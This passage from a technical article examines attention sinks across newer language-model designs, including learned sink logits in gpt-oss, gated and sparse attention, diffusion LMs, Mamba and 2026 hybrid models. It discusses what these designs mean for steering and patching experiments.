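The gates become the sensitive site. A steering vector r of strength λ, added to the normalized state, shifts the input to the sigmoid by λ r · w. If a gate stands at 0.116, a shift of 2 opens it to 0.49, and the head's output grows about fourfold. Skipping position 0 does not prevent this, because the gates act at every token. A useful test is to repeat a steering run with all gates frozen at their unsteered values, as Cheng and colleagues did with attention weights. Attention maps also need correcting, because a token with 90% of a head's attention contributes little if the gate is nearly closed.

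### A learned sink term in the softmax

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives its heads a sink that isn't a token. jianyuh (2025), in *LLM Architecture Evolution*, describes it as a learned logit. If b is that logit for a given head, the weights become

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik))

The extra term has no value vector, so its share of the attention adds nothing to the output. If b is 5 in the head from the first section, where the ordinary tokens have logits of 1, 0 and 0, those three tokens share 3% of the attention, as they did with a sink at position 0. The extra term receives the other 97%.

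If the learned term replaces the first token completely, blocking or patching position 0 becomes an ordinary edit. Two precautions remain:

- Analysis code that recomputes attention from queries and keys must include b. Leaving it out has the same effect as deleting the sink, and in this example it makes the three weights 32 times too large.
- Steering can still change how much a head writes. The learned term has no key, so adding λr to the query changes the gap between b and the logit of token j by −λ r · k_j / √d.

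The learned term often replaces the first-token sink only partly. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a term of this kind to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity didn't improve consistently either, so MiniMax left the term out of its final design. The first token may remain a sink because its logit varies with the query, while b is the same for every token. Anyone editing such a model has to check each head for both the learned sink and the first-token sink.

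MiniMax's final design makes the sink vulnerable in a different way. For each token, a small indexer scores blocks of 128 earlier tokens, and the attention heads can use only the 16 blocks it selects. Lai and colleagues found that the indexer learned to select the first block without being forced to, and that every head they examined gave the first token a substantial share of its attention. In a long text, the sink therefore exists only if its block is among the 16 selected. An edit that lowers the block's index score enough would remove the sink as abruptly as an attention knockout.

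### Added keys and values

Key and value biases give each head one extra learned key k′ and value v′, which every token can attend to. Unlike a learned logit, this pair receives an amount of attention that depends on the query, and it can add a constant vector to the output. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* lists these biases, gates and normalization layers as changes that can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

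A gate's effect depends on its placement, which would explain the apparent contradiction with the results above. A gate on the value vectors can't turn off one head's output at one token. In the 15-billion-parameter model, gating only those vectors cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token.

In models with added keys and values, the learned key-value pair needs to be checked. It is part of the model's parameters, so editing the residual stream does not change it. The first token needs a separate check because some heads may still use it as a sink.

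### When the sink moves during generation

Diffusion language models start from a text made of mask tokens and fill in many positions over a series of steps. They have no causal mask, so the first token can attend to later tokens. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that the sinks in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, move from step to step. The sinks are often mask tokens, and the set of masked positions keeps changing. Their value vectors are short, with an average norm of 2.36 in LLaDA compared with 7.60 for other tokens, which suggests no-op attention. A script that protects index 0 would miss these sinks, and a list made at the first step would miss later ones, so the search has to run again at every step.

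Zhang and colleagues fixed the sink in place by adding a special token that attends only to itself and that all other tokens can attend to. They compared it with gated attention on eight tests. The average scores work out as follows:

| Model | Unmodified | With sink token | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, started from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5B, started from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
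| 0.5B, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The gates made the 1.5-billion-parameter model perform worse, perhaps because its existing weights had to adapt to them. The sink token worked about equally well at the front and at the end of the text, which is good evidence that its effect depends on its isolation rather than its index. Since it attends only to itself, its state can't contain information about the text. The earlier points about probing and patching a fixed BOS token therefore apply to it wherever it is placed.

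Vision transformers use register tokens for a similar purpose. Jiang and colleagues recently showed that moving a trained model's large activations into an extra, untrained token while the model runs has the same effect without retraining.

Image generators based on diffusion transformers depend much less on their sinks. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the sink, meaning the most-attended token, in each head at each step of Stable Diffusion 3. The sink was at index 0 in fewer than 0.2% of cases in every layer they list, and they report an overall figure below 0.1%. Most sinks were early tokens of the text prompt, which come thousands of positions into the model's input.

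Wu and Summa found that blocking the top sink in one layer, or in three, did not measurably change how well the pictures matched 553 prompts. Blocking the top five lowered one of the preference scores by 0.002, a small but statistically clear drop. But blocking sinks changed the pictures about six times as much as blocking random tokens did.

I am wary of concluding that these sinks have no function. Even in the layer with the strongest concentration, the top token received only 9.5% of the attention on average. Removing that much raises the other weights by about a tenth, compared with a factor of 32 in the example head. The result may be due more to the weakness of these sinks than to diffusion.

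### Mamba and other recurrent layers

In Mamba, the first token is still the right place to look, but there are no softmax weights to edit. Each layer carries a state of fixed size from token to token. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* rewrites the layer's output at token l as a sum over earlier tokens j, in which each channel has the coefficient

(x_lᵀ S x_j) · Δ_j · exp(−a Σ_k Δ_k)

where the sum over k runs from j + 1 to l. S is a learned matrix, a is a positive constant, and Δ_j is a positive step size computed from token j. The exponential makes older tokens fade, yet in Falcon-Mamba-7B the first token still had the highest average sink score of any position.

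These coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. Removing the first token's term therefore subtracts its contribution and leaves the other coefficients in that layer unchanged, so the redistribution that makes attention knockout so harmful doesn't occur. A script can skip position 0 while the model reads the prompt, but afterwards it can't edit or protect the first token's cache entry, because the recurrent state has merged all the tokens. One edit to that state reaches all later text, so it replaces the cached first token as the place to make such an edit.

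### Which released models use which design

Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts 101 model entries, of which 22 contain recurrent or linear-attention layers. Only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention layers at all. Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, gives the designs of individual models, including these from October and November 2026:

| Model | Layers that mix tokens | What to check first |
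|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 recurrent, 24 gated attention | Recurrent states and gates |
| Qwen3.8-27B, as fine-tuned by Nous Research | 48 recurrent, 16 gated attention | Recurrent states and gates |
| Tencent Hy4 | 78 gated attention | Gates and the indexer's selection |
| Meta's 816B model | 62 gated attention, 46 of them with a sliding window | Gates |
| Recursive's 40B coding model | 49 attention with learned sinks, 35 of them with a sliding window | Learned term and first token |
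| MiniMax's successor to M3 | 60 sparse attention | First token and the indexer's selection |
| Mistral's 1T model | 72 sparse attention | First token and the indexer's selection |
| NVIDIA's 120B vision-language model | 40 Mamba-2, 8 attention | Recurrent states and first token |

The gallery lists no gate or learned sink for the last three models, but a short fact sheet can omit such details, so the model's code is more reliable.

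In the sliding-window layers of Recursive's model, a token can attend only to itself and the 512 tokens before it. Tokens after position 512 can't attend to position 0 in those layers, so any sink they use there must be the learned term or a nearby token. The first token can serve as a sink for the whole text only in the 14 global layers.

Kimi K3 and its successor also change the residual stream. Their Attention Residuals give later layers a weighted average of earlier outputs instead of their sum, so a large value doesn't automatically persist. In the small models tested in *Do New Attention Mechanisms*, Attention Residuals cut the largest activation from 97.9 to 38.9, while attention to the first token went from 18% to 20%. Those models never learned their retrieval task, so they are a poor guide to Kimi.

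Despite its title, that study tested contexts of at most 768 tokens. Its million-token test of Kimi K3 is only planned, with thresholds fixed in advance. An average of less than 5% of attention on the first token would count as a cure, and more than 20% as a failure. The average would cover only the 24 attention layers, about a quarter of the network, because the recurrent layers have no attention weights.

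In the study, the strength of the sink depended on the training objective. The same ungated model put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when it had to predict every token, but only 4.9% when training scored just the final answer. Accuracy was similar, at 32.0% and 33.3% respectively. However, returning any value mentioned in the text would have scored 25%, so neither version had learned much. The experiment supports the view that sinks arise when heads must produce output at tokens where they have nothing to add. It also means that you can't tell from an architecture diagram alone whether a particular model has a sink.
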